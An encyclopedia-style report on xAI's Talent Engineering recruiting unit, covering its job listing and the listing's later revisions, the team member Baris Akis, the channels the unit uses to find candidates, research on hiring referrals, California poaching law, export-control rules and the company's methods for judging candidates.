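# xAI's Talent Engineering unit, the recruiting team that reports to Elon Musk

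## The job listing and the company that published it

Talent Engineering is a recruiting team at xAI, the artificial intelligence company that Elon Musk started in 2023. xAI calls the team's members talent engineers and expects them to find gifted people, assess them and manage the hiring until it is complete. Nearly everything the public knows about the team comes from one job listing, in which xAI describes it as a "small, elite unit reporting directly to Elon". The listing drew press attention in January 2026, partly for that phrase and partly for a salary of up to $240,000 a year.

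### xAI from 2023 to 2026

Musk and Jared Birchall, who runs Musk's family office, incorporated a business called X.AI in March 2023, and the company introduced itself to the public that July (Fortune, 2023). Eleven co-founders joined Musk. From the start, xAI advertised on its new website for experienced engineers and researchers to work in the San Francisco Bay Area.

xAI's best-known product is the chatbot Grok. In March 2025 the company merged with X, the social network formerly called Twitter. Grok posted praise of Hitler on X in the summer of 2025. Late that year it produced large numbers of sexual images there of people who had not consented to them, and governments around the world began to investigate, according to Fortune (2026).

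Investors still backed the company. In January 2026 xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion in a Series E, a late round of private fundraising, against a target of $15 billion. The round valued xAI at more than $230 billion, but its business was much weaker than that valuation suggests. Bloomberg Government's *Musk's SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026), published a few weeks later, describes the parent company of xAI and X as having billions of dollars of debt and little revenue, much of it from Musk's other companies. So xAI had plenty of money to hire with in early 2026, far more of it from investors and lenders than from customers.

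SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI on 2 February 2026, according to SatNews' *SpaceX Consolidates xAI Operations Amid Co-Founder Departures and Cultural Realignment* (2026). SpaceX paid entirely in its own shares, in a deal that valued xAI at $250 billion, as Sherry (2026) reported in *Elon Musk Admits xAI 'Wasn't Built Right'*. The Star's *Musk reorganises xAI after SpaceX merger* (2026) values the two companies together at $1.25 trillion and adds that half of xAI's twelve founders had left by the middle of that month. Because SpaceX paid in shares, anyone whom xAI had paid partly in equity (company shares or rights to them) now had a stake in SpaceX.

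Axios' *SpaceX deal for xAI puts Elon Musk to the test* (2026) described an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public, as the apparent next step. SpaceX went public in June, and Riley's *SpaceX showed investors an AI device before IPO; Musk denies it* (2026) referred to the IPO as a past event on 1 July. The shares then fell. By mid-July, short sellers, who profit when a share price drops, had made more than 185 million short sales against the company and had billions of dollars in paper gains, according to Landymore's *Short Sellers Are Having a Field Day Betting Against SpaceX* (2026).

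The AI business also changed its name to SpaceXAI on 6 July 2026, and Moon (2026), in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*, reported the announcement the next day. On 4 October Musk promised to change the name again, to SpaceXSI, after President Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Constantin (2026), in *Elon Musk says SpaceXAI will be renamed SpaceXSI after Trump's AI order*, reports that Musk wrote that the company "will make that change" but set no date, and that the company's account on X still had the name SpaceXAI. Some outlets reported the change as already made, including DonanımHaber in its Turkish headline, *Elon Musk, Donald Trump istedi diye SpaceXAI'ın ismini SpaceXSI yaptı*. Every known copy of the talent engineer listing, including one from August 2026, is under the name xAI.

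### What xAI wrote in the listing

The fullest text is xAI's *Talent Engineer* (2025), on a job board for companies in which the investor Duke Capital Partners holds a stake. It opens with xAI's usual description of itself as a small company with a flat structure, where every employee is "hands-on" and leadership goes to people who show initiative. xAI describes the team as new and says it approaches recruiting with a "first-principles and engineering mindset". Reasoning from first principles, a favourite idea of Musk's, means working a problem out from basic facts instead of copying others. The team works with xAI's engineers and recruiters to find new ways of hiring exceptional people quickly, so Talent Engineering operates alongside an ordinary recruiting department.

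Recruiters divide hiring into stages. Sourcing is finding possible candidates, including people who have not applied. Screening is the first check on whether someone deserves an interview. Closing is getting the chosen person to accept an offer. Large technology companies often give these stages to different people, and the manager of the team with the vacancy usually has the main say in who gets the job. xAI wants a talent engineer to handle all the stages, "end to end". For any vacancy, the talent engineer first asks, "Who are the absolute best people in the world for this role?" The talent engineer then has to build a system for identifying, contacting and attracting those people, and run it personally.

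The job is less unusual than the press coverage might suggest. On 24 February 2026 xAI advertised on the same job board for technical recruiters, who would also handle hiring from search to signing, "identifying, engaging, and closing exceptional technical talent". As advertised, a talent engineer differs from an xAI recruiter in having an engineering background, designing a recruiting method as well as following one, and reporting to Musk.

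xAI wants someone who believes that building a strong team is an engineering problem, and who is a "nerdy engineer at heart" but seen by friends as a "people person". Applicants should have built things of their own, "even as a kid", such as personal projects, open-source software or clever hacks. They should have worked somewhere with "incredible talent density", meaning an unusually high share of very able colleagues, and have brought in good people and helped with recruiting there. They don't need to write code every day, but they should be comfortable with vibe coding, or making software by telling an AI in plain language what to build, and learn technical ideas quickly enough to evaluate candidates.

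xAI does not mention a degree, a minimum number of years of work or a previous job as a recruiter, all of which are common requirements. It wants an engineer who has recruited on the side, and it relies on that person's "intuitive understanding of what excellence looks like" in both technical and non-technical fields. xAI does not resolve the tension between relying on intuition and having a system that other people can run and check. A talent engineer who picks people by feel may pick well, but xAI loses the method when that engineer leaves.

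xAI suggests finding candidates through referrals, networking at events, competitions and particular online communities, and warns that LinkedIn alone will rarely turn up the best people. It doesn't mention poaching, which is recruiting people who work for a competitor, but most of the best candidates for AI jobs already work in AI, so hiring them would often involve poaching. The methods xAI lists are for recruiting people individually. They don't include the acqui-hire, in which a company buys another company, or licenses its technology, mainly to obtain its staff. Acqui-hires were a prominent topic when the listing became news. Shibu (2026), in *xAI Is Paying Up to $240,000 a Year for This Job*, compared the new unit with two of them: Meta's agreement in December 2025 to buy the startup Manus for more than $2 billion, and Google's $2.4 billion deal in July 2025 to hire key people from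 the coding company Windsurf and license its technology.

The interview process has four steps: the application, a 30-minute introductory call "with a talent engineer", a presentation, and a final visit to meet the team. xAI doesn't specify a subject for the presentation and includes no coding test. It aims to finish within two weeks and to hold interviews in person "when applicable".

The job is in Palo Alto, California, and pays between $120,000 and $240,000 a year. The headline figure is the top of that range. xAI also offers equity, though it does not state how much, along with health insurance, a retirement plan and other usual benefits. Shibu describes the unit as a hiring "strike force", but the phrase does not appear in the listing.

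### When xAI published it, and what changed

The listing is dated 24 October 2025 on the Duke board, almost three months before the press reports of 19 and 20 January 2026, which made it seem new. If the Duke date is right, xAI was already looking for talent engineers, and at least planning the unit, before the January fundraising round and well before the SpaceX purchase.

The posting dates from October, but some of its wording may be newer. The copy that bears the date is a snapshot from 16 April 2026, and an employer can edit a posting without changing its original date. This matters most for the phrase about Musk. In the earliest known snapshot, of xAI's *Talent Engineer* on the jobs site Outscal on 8 February 2026, the unit already reports "directly to Elon". Shibu's article traces the phrase back to 20 January. No copy from 2025 has surfaced, so the phrase may have been in the original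 posting or xAI may have added it later.

In the February copy, xAI expects "all engineers" to have strong communication skills. A copy of 7 March on another site, Refresh, says "all employees" instead and adds a link to a recruitment privacy notice. The Duke copy has the older wording, although its snapshot was taken more than five weeks after the Refresh one, so the Duke board was probably still displaying a text that xAI had since revised. That text need not be as old as October, because the February copy has the same wording.

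The larger revision had appeared by 11 April 2026, when xAI's *Talent Engineer* listing on aijobs.app had new headings, no interview steps and a new requirement. Applicants had to be US citizens or nationals, permanent residents, refugees or people with asylum, or be eligible for authorisation from the State Department. The requirement comes from the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the US export rules that limit who may have access to military and related technology. Rockets fall under these rules, so the new owner is the obvious explanation, though the requirement was still absent on 7 March, a month after the purchase.

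The arms-control clause in the listing was general paperwork, not something specific to the unit. xAI's *Technical Recruiter*, a later version of the ordinary recruiter listing, has the same headings and requirement, and the recruiter post on xAI's own jobs page uses identical wording. It is less clear why the interview steps are missing. xAI may have changed how it chose talent engineers, or the new layout may have had no place for the steps. The description of the team, the duties and the pay range did not change.

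The job had closed by 24 August 2026. The investment firm 8VC's job board lists xAI's *Talent Engineer* under the same job number as the Duke board, with a note that the company is no longer accepting applications. We can't tell from the closure whether xAI filled the post, because employers also take listings down when they give up on a post or move the work elsewhere.

Some of the material surrounding the text on these sites did not come from xAI. In its summary, Outscal describes candidates as comfortable "evaluating candidates with 'vibe coding'", which garbles two separate points in the original. Refresh lists Node.js, JavaScript and TypeScript as required skills, but xAI mentions none of them.

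### Size, budget, powers and hires

The job listing describes what xAI would like to have. It describes the unit's size only as "small". The interview steps include a first call with a talent engineer, which suggests that xAI already had at least one by early February 2026 or expected to have one by the time anyone applied. The listing gives no budget, and its salary range covers a single post, so outsiders cannot work out from it what the unit may spend on events, competitions or offers.

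The unit's powers are just as unclear. Carrying a hire through "end to end" could mean that a talent engineer decides whom xAI employs and on what terms, or that the talent engineer does all the recruiting work and someone else approves the offer. xAI does not say that the unit may set pay, overrule an engineering manager or create a vacancy.

The phrase "reporting directly to Elon" is, on its own, weak evidence of how xAI works from day to day, because it is xAI's own wording in a text meant to make a job attractive. On 11 February 2026, nine days after the purchase, The Information published a chart of more than fifty executives at SpaceX and xAI. It counted only four people who reported directly to Musk at SpaceX, compared with 21 who reported to Gwynne Shotwell, the company's president. xAI still kept the phrase in the March and April copies of the listing. The chart and the listing can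 both be accurate, since a chart of senior executives may leave out a small team, and "reporting" may mean that talent engineers can take a question straight to Musk without formally reporting to him.

xAI has not named anyone the unit hired. The company did make some notable hires while the listing was open. In March 2026 it poached Andrew Milich and Jason Ginsberg from Cursor, a company that makes AI tools for programmers and was valued at $29.3 billion in its last funding round, according to Fortune (2026). They are the kind of people a talent engineer would try to recruit. Sherry reports their arrival and names a member of Talent Engineering in the same article, but does not connect the two. The first contact may have come from someone in the unit, from Musk, or from an xAI engineer who knew them.

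### Baris Akis

Sherry names one member of the unit, Baris Akis, the only person the press has identified as part of it. On 13 March 2026, Musk apologised on X to people xAI had wrongly turned down and wrote that he and Akis were going through the records. Musk gave Akis's account name but no job title, so reporters had to supply one.

Four publications describe Akis's job differently. Business Insider's *Elon Musk says xAI missed talented candidates* (2026) says he "works on the xAI talent engineering team". Sherry, writing for the business magazine Inc., calls him the head of Talent Engineering. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits xAI Was Built Wrong and Announces New Hiring Push* calls him xAI's operations chief, and The American Bazaar calls him the company's head of HR.

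The first description is the safest. Sherry's agrees with it about the team and differs only about the rank. A third source, the venture capital site VCBeast, also supports it, crediting Akis in its profile with "an active Talent Engineering role at xAI". No other source supports the remaining two titles. They look like guesses from the context, since it would be reasonable to assume that a man who reviews old applications with the chief executive is the head of HR. It is less certain that Akis leads the unit. Inc. is a serious publication and Sherry may have had good grounds for the title, but no statement from xAI confirms it.

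Akis has no settled title, but he is more or less the person xAI's listing describes: an engineer by training who knows several hundred other engineers and has opinions about which of them are good. He trained as a computer scientist at Stanford and began raising and investing venture money while he was still an undergraduate. He co-founded Human Capital, an investment firm, and is its president and managing partner. In his early twenties he backed Brex, a financial technology company. According to VCBeast, he found companies worth backing through his relationships with more than 500 software engineers whom he had personally advised on their careers, which is work much like recruiting.

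VCBeast lists the Human Capital posts as current, so Akis may be working for xAI alongside his own firm, and the salary range in the listing may not apply to him. He also seems to have been in Musk's circle before the listing existed. *Network of the Department of Government Efficiency*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, mentions him in a passage about the people who planned Musk's cost-cutting project in the US government around the start of 2025. If so, Akis, the only known talent engineer, was probably not hired through the 30-minute call and presentation.

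The review that Musk announced is also the earliest work that outsiders can trace to a named member of the unit. Akis and Musk were searching xAI's files for false negatives, the recruiters' term for good candidates whom the selection process rejects or never interviews.

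## Where the unit looks for candidates

Talent engineers ordinarily start with people who, unlike the past applicants in xAI's old files, may never have thought of applying. xAI describes a particular method for finding such people.

### Starting with names

In its listing, xAI tells the talent engineer to start from the best people in the world for a role, not from the applications. If the company needed someone to lead its work on coding tools, the talent engineer would find out who built the best existing ones and look for a way to reach each of them, perhaps through a mutual friend or a message from Musk. A recruiter who works from applications might instead narrow a thousand CVs to ten.

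Screening applications can only find people who apply, and in AI the best people often don't. Fortune describes the pool of AI-focused workers Musk was hiring from in March 2026 as extremely limited. In a field that small, a well-connected engineer can probably name a good share of the leading people, most of whom have jobs and no reason to read job boards.

The method takes a lot of time per hire. xAI tells talent engineers to use it for "any hiring need", but it suits filling a few senior posts much better than hiring hundreds of AI tutors, who write and grade training material for Grok. It also favours people whose work outsiders can see, such as an engineer who wrote a popular open-source program. An equally good engineer who spent five years on an unreleased system at Google may be left off the list unless the talent engineer knows someone who worked there.

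xAI still takes applications in the usual way. On xAI's *Careers* page, the company invites anyone to send a CV and a "statement of exceptional work". The talent engineer's search runs beside that route, through referrals, events, competitions and online communities.

### Referrals

Referrals from current employees can reach engineers who work on unreleased systems, because former colleagues know what those engineers did. Referrals miss people who have never worked or studied with anyone at xAI. xAI evidently values referrals, since it wants talent engineers who have brought good people to their previous employers.

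In *The Value of Hiring through Employee Referrals*, Burks, Cowgill, Hoffman and colleagues (2015) studied the personnel records of nine large companies: seven call-centre firms, one trucking firm and one technology firm. Referred applicants were more likely than others to get an offer and more likely to accept it, although their measured skills were about the same. Once hired, they were no more productive on most measures, but they did better on rarer events: referred truckers had fewer accidents and referred technology workers produced more patents. Referred workers were also substantially less likely to quit. In call centres and trucking, where the researchers could calculate profit per worker, lower turnover and cheaper recruiting made referred workers considerably more profitable.

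The finding on patents is the most relevant to xAI, but it comes from a single technology company. Personnel records also can't fully separate the effect of a referral from the kind of person who gets one. Pallais and Sands (2016) addressed that problem in *Why the Referential Treatment?* by running three field experiments in an online labour market, where they hired referred and non-referred workers themselves. Referred workers performed better and stayed with the work longer than their visible characteristics would predict, so the referral itself was informative. They did especially well when they worked directly with the person who had referred them.

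In a more recent experiment, *What Do Employee Referral Programs Do?* (2023), Friebel, Heinz, Hoffman and colleagues introduced referral programmes in randomly chosen stores of a grocery chain. Larger bonuses brought in more referrals but worse ones, and the total number stayed modest. Attrition nevertheless fell by 15 percent, mainly because workers who had not been referred also stayed longer. The best-supported explanation was that employees liked being involved in hiring. AI researchers differ greatly from grocery staff, but if the same holds at xAI, a small unit that does all the recruiting itself would benefit less from referrals than one that involves the engineers.

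How well the two people know each other also matters. *A Causal Test of the Strength of Weak Ties* (Rajkumar, Saint-Jacques, Bojinov and colleagues, 2022) analysed five years of experiments that varied the connections of more than 20 million people through LinkedIn's feature for suggesting new contacts. Moderately weak ties led to more job moves than close ones did. That favours a recruiter like Akis, who knows several hundred engineers, over an engineer who asks close friends. The finding also counts slightly against xAI's warning about LinkedIn, although the study measured how often people changed jobs, not whether they were the best in the world.

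Critics of referrals usually object that they reproduce the existing staff. Beaman, Keleher and Magruder (2018), in *Do Job Networks Disadvantage Women?*, tested this during a recruitment drive in Malawi by asking applicants to refer others under different rules. Men who could refer anyone named few women, but men required to name a woman were able to find qualified ones.

Defenders of referrals can cite the second result in reply. People know a wider range of people than the ones they name first, so a talent engineer can get a more varied list by asking more specific questions. Defenders can also say that some resemblance is desirable, since a company with excellent engineers should want more people like them. That argument holds only if the company is happy with its current staff. Musk said in March 2026 that xAI "wasn't built right" the first time, as Sherry reported, which weakens the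 case for replacing the people who built it with similar ones.

### Events and competitions

Recruiters go to events to meet people who are not looking for a job. In October 2024, Musk held a recruiting party for xAI in OpenAI's former San Francisco headquarters (Robison, 2024, *Inside Elon Musk's AI party at OpenAI's old headquarters*). A party like that reaches people who live nearby and already know someone on the guest list, so it reaches many of the same people as referrals.

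Hackathons give programmers xAI doesn't already know a chance to show what they can do. Participants build something in a few hours or days, and judges pick winners. xAI held a three-hour evening hackathon with Vercel, a web-hosting company, in San Francisco in September 2025. A much larger one followed at xAI's Palo Alto offices on 6 and 7 December. It lasted 24 hours, and programmers had to apply for a place by 22 November, according to LatestLY's *xAI Hackathon* (2025). A participant who writes as ashikshafi08 counted about 420 engineers there and posted a photograph of Musk at the event.

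The December hackathon, held six weeks after the date on the talent engineer listing, had a category close to the unit's own work. In the "Grok Recruiter" track, xAI wanted tools that "identify, evaluate, and engage engineering and research talent". Entrants could build software to search GitHub, X or LinkedIn, and could also automate messages to candidates, technical tests or reference checks. xAI looked for measurable "precision" and "recall". Precision is the share of the people a tool selects who are good, and recall is the share of the good people it finds, so a tool with poor recall produces many false negatives.

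So xAI was interested in software that could do part of a talent engineer's search. Its description of the track did not mention Talent Engineering, and no source reports that the company adopted any of the entries. The winner of each track got a trip to a SpaceX launch and the runner-up got branded merchandise, but the prizes did not include a job.

Hackathons can still lead to jobs even when jobs aren't offered as prizes. The participant with the photograph spent about 17 hours building an AI interviewer that takes candidates through spoken and coding rounds, and he ended his account by inviting interested teams to contact him. xAI also asks applicants for its ordinary recruiter job for experience with hiring events and measuring their return, so it does use events to recruit. But that job is in the recruiting department, not Talent Engineering, and nobody has reported how many hackathon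 entrants xAI hired.

In August 2026 the company announced the results of a 12-hour "Grokathon" in San Francisco. The winning team used Grok to turn the compiled software of a 1995 car's engine computer back into readable code, according to Basenor's *xAI Grokathon 2026* (2026). A talent engineer would want to know who did such hard and unusual work, but Basenor's account doesn't mention recruitment.

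All these events were in the San Francisco Bay Area, and they rewarded people who could build a working product overnight. A researcher who takes a year to find a better training method has little reason to enter. The same is true of a senior engineer with small children, or someone whose employer forbids outside projects.

### Online communities and Musk's posts

Online communities have the widest reach of the four channels, and xAI has an advantage there because it shares an owner with X. Musk has recruited on X for years. In May 2024, just after xAI raised money at a $24 billion valuation, he posted an appeal that began "Join xAI if you believe in our mission of understanding the universe". Fortune (2024) read it as a signal that people who disliked Musk's politics should not apply.

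In a post like this, Musk addresses everyone who reads X and waits to see who answers, while a talent engineer, according to the listing, is supposed to pick the person first. The post can turn up someone no talent engineer would have thought to look for. But it also draws many responses that somebody has to sort, and it reaches few engineers who have left X or avoid Musk.

New staff also help advertise xAI. When the AI researcher Devendra Chaplot joined SpaceX and xAI in March 2026, he announced it on X with a photograph of himself and Musk. Business Today's *Indians in Musk's AI orbit* (2026) reports that trolling followed, and that some users attacked Musk for hiring another Indian engineer. Foreign engineers considering a job at xAI could see both the announcement and those replies.

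### Google, Meta, Tesla and SpaceX

xAI's staff came mostly from the places one would expect. By August 2025 it had hired at least 40 former Google employees, including at least 19 researchers and engineers who joined that year. The Information compiled the figures from employees' profiles and posts on LinkedIn and X, so they are minimums, and without a headcount they don't give Google's share of the company. Igor Babuschkin and Christian Szegedy, two of xAI's co-founders, had also come from Google. Both had left xAI by then.

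Meta was another large source, losing at least 14 engineers to xAI between January and late August 2025, according to Sharma (2025) in *xAI Expands Engineering Team as AI Talent War Intensifies*. Gulf News' *Elon Musk lures Zuckerberg’s AI stars, but not with cash* attributes the number to Business Insider and adds that some accounts put it at 18. A person with direct knowledge told The Information that xAI also recruited aggressively from Amazon and ByteDance, TikTok's parent company.

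Almost all this hiring came before 24 October 2025, the date on the talent engineer listing. xAI could already hire dozens of people from its largest rivals without an "elite unit", or at least without a publicly known one. Referrals could explain the clustering, since each former Google engineer knows many others, but so could xAI simply recruiting where experienced people worked.

Musk's other companies are another source of candidates. In xAI's early days, The Information reported that Ethan Knight, who had led a computer vision team for Tesla's self-driving technology, was the third engineer to leave Tesla for xAI. The others had worked on supercomputing, the Autopilot driver-assistance system and AI infrastructure. Musk wrote on X in April 2024 that Knight had been about to join OpenAI, so he would have gone to either xAI or a competitor. That June, some Tesla shareholders sued Musk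 in Delaware, alleging that he had diverted talent and resources from Tesla to xAI.

Recruiting from SpaceX has been simpler since it bought xAI. In June 2026 Jack Garabedian, an engineer at SpaceX's satellite-internet service Starlink, took over the team of several hundred people who train Grok in subjects from finance to science. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026), citing an internal note, reports that he replaced Diego Pasini, a college-aged engineer who had been at xAI for a year and a half. Garabedian had been with SpaceX since 2021. Musk's managers probably picked someone they knew and trusted rather than searching widely. Companies often fill jobs this way, and it requires no sourcing.

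### The hires of March 2026

The hires that best fit the listing were Andrew Milich and Jason Ginsberg, who joined from Cursor in March 2026. Musk had just told a conference that xAI was "currently behind on coding" and would overtake its competitors by the middle of the year. A person with direct knowledge told The Information that both had been senior leaders at Cursor and were to report to Musk. *Amid xAI co-founder exits, Elon Musk poaches key engineers* (Business Today, 2026) reports that both confirmed the move on X. *Not 'Used to Losing'* (Pearl, 2026) reports that SpaceX later bought Cursor for $60 billion in a deal that closed in mid-August.

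Aman Gottumukkala joined in the same month. He had founded Firebender, a coding assistant for people who write Android apps, and says he grew it to millions in revenue with a team of three. One web page wrongly credits him with founding a recruiting startup, which would make him seem a natural fit for Talent Engineering. William Zeng, a former Roblox engineer who co-founded the coding startup Sweep, announced that he was joining too, according to *xAI Hires Firebender’s Aman Gottumukkala and Sweep Co‑Founder William Zeng*, a summary by the aggregator Particle.

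Unlike the others, Chaplot did not come from a coding startup. The Next Web (2026) reports that he was on the founding team of the French company Mistral and then of Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI startup, which he left for xAI in March. Before that, he worked in Facebook's AI research division.

xAI had a specific weakness in coding, and four of these five people had helped build or run coding tools that others were already using. A talent engineer who followed the listing to the letter might have written down much the same names. No source connects any of the five to the unit, however. Business Today comes closest, by mentioning Akis in the same article as Gottumukkala and Chaplot, but only for his part in reviewing old applications. Musk may well have recruited some of them himself: Milich and Ginsberg were to report to him, and Chaplot wrote that he would be working closely with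 him.

### Poaching and the law

California law makes poaching unusually easy. Section 16600 of the state's Business and Professions Code voids almost any contract that stops a person from working in a lawful profession. An engineer who has signed a non-compete clause, a promise not to join a competitor, can still leave Google on a Friday and start at xAI on Monday. Since January 2024, the ban has explicitly covered clauses signed in other states. The main exception is for the sale of a business, so a founder who sells a company can make a binding promise not to compete with the buyer.

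New employees are also often legally free to recruit their old colleagues. In 2018 a California appeals court refused to enforce an agreement that barred former employees of one nurse-staffing agency from recruiting its staff for another. Rival companies may not agree to avoid recruiting each other's staff. In 2010 the Justice Department made Apple, Google and four other technology companies give up such agreements on antitrust grounds.

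Trade-secret law is the main remaining limit. It protects valuable information that a company keeps confidential, such as source code, and it binds employees after they leave. Some American courts will bar a person from a new job on the theory that they would inevitably use their old employer's secrets there. California's courts reject that theory, so a company has to show that someone actually took or misused its secrets.

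xAI learned how hard that is when it was on the losing side of poaching. In September 2025 it sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI had hired away its employees and encouraged them to steal confidential information, including source code. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026. She wrote that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI" and had instead pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026). The litigator Sarah Tishler, whom the law firm Beck Reed Riden quotes from an Ars Technica article, summed up the principle: "hiring from a competitor is not the same as stealing trade secrets from one."

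Lin let xAI try again, and it brought a narrower case about Xuechen Li, a former senior engineer. She dismissed that case on 15 June with prejudice, which means xAI can't file the same claims again. xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to reveal confidential information about Grok, or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have revealed any, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk’s xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) explains that, in Lin's view, asking a new employee to talk about past work does not amount to encouraging theft.

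The defeat is useful to xAI's talent engineers because the reasoning that protected OpenAI also protects xAI when it hires an engineer from Google or Cursor and asks what they worked on there. That reasoning wouldn't cover asking for the former employer's code.

### Export controls

By April 2026 xAI had added the arms-export requirement to the talent engineer listing, which is in tension with the instruction to find the best people in the world. Under these rules, showing controlled technical data to a foreigner counts as an export even if both people are in Palo Alto. An engineer who has worked in California for years on a temporary visa still counts as a foreigner and needs authorisation from the State Department.

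In August 2023 the Justice Department sued SpaceX for discouraging refugees and people with asylum from applying for jobs, on the mistaken ground that export law allowed it to hire only citizens and permanent residents. The department dropped the case in February 2025. The export-law requirement that xAI added after SpaceX bought it lists refugees and people with asylum as eligible.

The restriction could rule out many AI researchers, because the State Department's general policy is to refuse authorisations for Chinese nationals. *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (MacroPolo, 2024) estimated that 38 percent of the top AI researchers at American institutions had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than had earned it in the United States. Many have probably since become permanent residents or citizens, so the rule affects a smaller share, but nobody knows how much smaller.

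xAI may not apply the rule strictly to AI jobs. Its ordinary recruiters, who have little need to see rocket designs, face the same clause. In July 2026 xAI was still offering visa sponsorship on its careers page, to "support international talent".

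## How candidates are judged, and who gets missed

In its job listing, xAI relies on the talent engineer's "strong judgment" to identify exceptional candidates in every field where the company hires, without defining what makes a candidate exceptional. The same person might have to assess a chip designer one week and a lawyer the next.

### The talent engineer as judge

The traits in the listing, such as having built things as a child and worked in very strong teams, are requirements for talent engineers, not for the people they recruit. But people tend to rate others like themselves highly, so an engineer who got the job partly because they wrote games at twelve may well ask candidates what they built as children.

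Some of the traits are easy to check. Anyone can try a product that an applicant built, and open-source projects have dated records of who wrote which part. Childhood projects are harder to verify, since most no longer exist. xAI can confirm where an applicant has worked, but whether those employers had "incredible talent density" is a matter of opinion, and in practice recruiters may judge it by how famous the employers are. xAI could test how quickly an applicant understands technical material by giving them an hour to read an unfamiliar paper and then having an expert ask them questions.

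Whether someone's friends see them as a "people person" is subjective, but xAI could check a talent engineer's judgment over time. The talent engineer would have to write down a prediction for each candidate, and xAI would have to compare it with the person's work a year or two later. xAI would also have to follow some of the people it rejected to learn which good candidates the talent engineer had turned away. It has not said whether it keeps such records.

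By April 2026 xAI was listing these traits as "basic qualifications", a heading employers normally use for minimum requirements. For its ordinary technical recruiters, the same heading lists a more conventional requirement of at least five years of recruiting for technical roles. Experience is easier to check than these traits, but it probably does little to predict who will be good at the job. *A Meta-Analysis of the Criterion-Related Validity of Prehire Work Experience* (Van Iddekinge, Arnold, Frieder and colleagues, 2019) found a correlation of only about 0.06 between earlier experience and performance in a new job, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

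The evidence on early promise is mixed. In *Creativity and Occupational Accomplishments Among Intellectually Precocious Youths*, Wai, Lubinski and Benbow (2005) followed nearly 2,000 people who had scored in the top 1 percent on ability tests at about 13. Even within that group, those with higher scores had more patents and doctorates twenty years later. But in *Recent Discoveries on the Acquisition of the Highest Levels of Human Performance*, Güllich, Barth, Hambrick and colleagues (2025) reviewed the careers of top scientists, musicians, athletes and chess players, and found that the best young performers and the best adult ones were largely different people. This research gives talent engineers some support for treating a childhood project as a good sign, but much less for treating its absence as a bad one.

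### Musk on résumés and researchers

Musk described his own approach in a February 2026 podcast with John Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, and interviewer Dwarkesh Patel. According to Munis, in *'Don't look at the résumé'*, he said interviewers should ignore the résumé and, if a candidate has not impressed them after 20 minutes, "believe the conversation, not the paper". He called this advice aspirational and admitted that he had sometimes hired people from Google or Apple on the assumption that they would succeed at once. He also said he had once given too little weight to "goodness of heart". In Patel's transcript, Musk adds that people can work on SpaceX's Starship without rocket experience if they are smart, hardworking and trustworthy.

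He has good grounds for doubting famous employers. Groysberg, Lee and Nanda (2008), in *Can They Take It With Them?*, tracked star stock analysts who changed firms. The analysts' performance fell immediately and stayed lower for at least five years, with the largest drops among those who moved alone or to a weaker firm. Those who brought colleagues with them showed no significant drop. Software engineers may differ from analysts, but the result supports hiring colleagues together, as xAI did with Milich and Ginsberg from Cursor. It is also a reason to be careful about judging people by past achievements, which depend partly on where they worked.

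Musk's dislike of credentials extends to job titles. In July 2025 Aditya Gupta, an employee of X, posted that xAI was looking for "researchers and engineers". Musk replied that xAI was dropping the distinction that day because it disguised a two-tier system. "There are only engineers," he wrote, calling "researcher" a relic of academia and a "pretentious, low-accountability term". Gupta then corrected the post to "solid engineers", according to The American Bazaar.

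There is a reasonable case for dropping the title. In an AI company the same person often thinks of a training method and writes the code for it, and having two titles can give one kind of work more prestige than the other. But people whose best work is in published papers may conclude that xAI doesn't value it. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the change has affected who gets hired. The application form for xAI's recruiter job still has a space for a Google Scholar page, which lists a person's academic publications, and the company has since hired researchers, including Chaplot.

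### Three bullet points

Musk's companies have built this preference for achievements into their job applications. In January 2026, Tesla asked engineers applying to work on its AI chip to send, instead of a résumé, three bullet points about the hardest technical problems they had solved, according to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk Is Now Reading All SpaceX Job Applications Himself*.

On 21 May Musk used much the same format for xAI. The American Bazaar (2026) reported that he wanted "world-class engineers/physicists", even those with "zero prior experience in AI". He asked them to email about three bullet points "demonstrating evidence of exceptional ability". He did not require experience because "smart humans figure it out fast", but wrote that having "made a very complex thing do useful work" would be a major plus.

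Despite its headline, Entrepreneur reports that Musk promised to read only the applications that passed an initial "sanity check". Nobody has reported who does the checking. It could be talent engineers, ordinary recruiters or software, and the check may well turn away more people than Musk does.

On 1 August Musk made a similar call for engineers and skilled tradespeople to build and run data centres. *Elon Musk wants engineers and trade talent* (Pringle, 2026) quotes the whole post, in which he asks for three bullet points and, this time, a résumé. A résumé makes sense for electricians, whose licences and training matter. In October SpaceX had 2,500 vacancies and still put experience ahead of degrees, according to La República's *¿Quiere trabajar en SpaceX?* (2026).

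Personnel psychologists have studied a more careful version of the three bullet points. In the "behavioural consistency" method, applicants describe past achievements relevant to the job, and trained raters score them against a scale. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Validity of Methods for Rating Training and Experience in Personnel Selection*, McDaniel, Schmidt and Hunter (1988) estimated a correlation of 0.45 between these scores and job performance, compared with 0.11 for a method that simply gives points for years of training and experience. Both figures may be too high because they rely on an older way of adjusting the data, but the gap between them is large.

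Musk is probably right to ask for achievements instead of years of experience. How much xAI benefits depends on how it scores applicants' emails, and it has not published a scale. Three bullet points take a few minutes to write, which encourages everyone to apply, including people who would never fill in a long form. A reader can't tell from one line how much of a project the applicant did.

### The tests for engineers

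Software engineers who apply in the ordinary way have to demonstrate their skills. The steps in xAI's *Exceptional Software Engineer* listing include a 15-minute call, a take-home project and an on-site technical interview. The application form also has a question about at least one exceptional product the applicant has built. In another copy of the listing, xAI replaces the project with two technical interviews, one on coding and one on designing software that runs across many computers.

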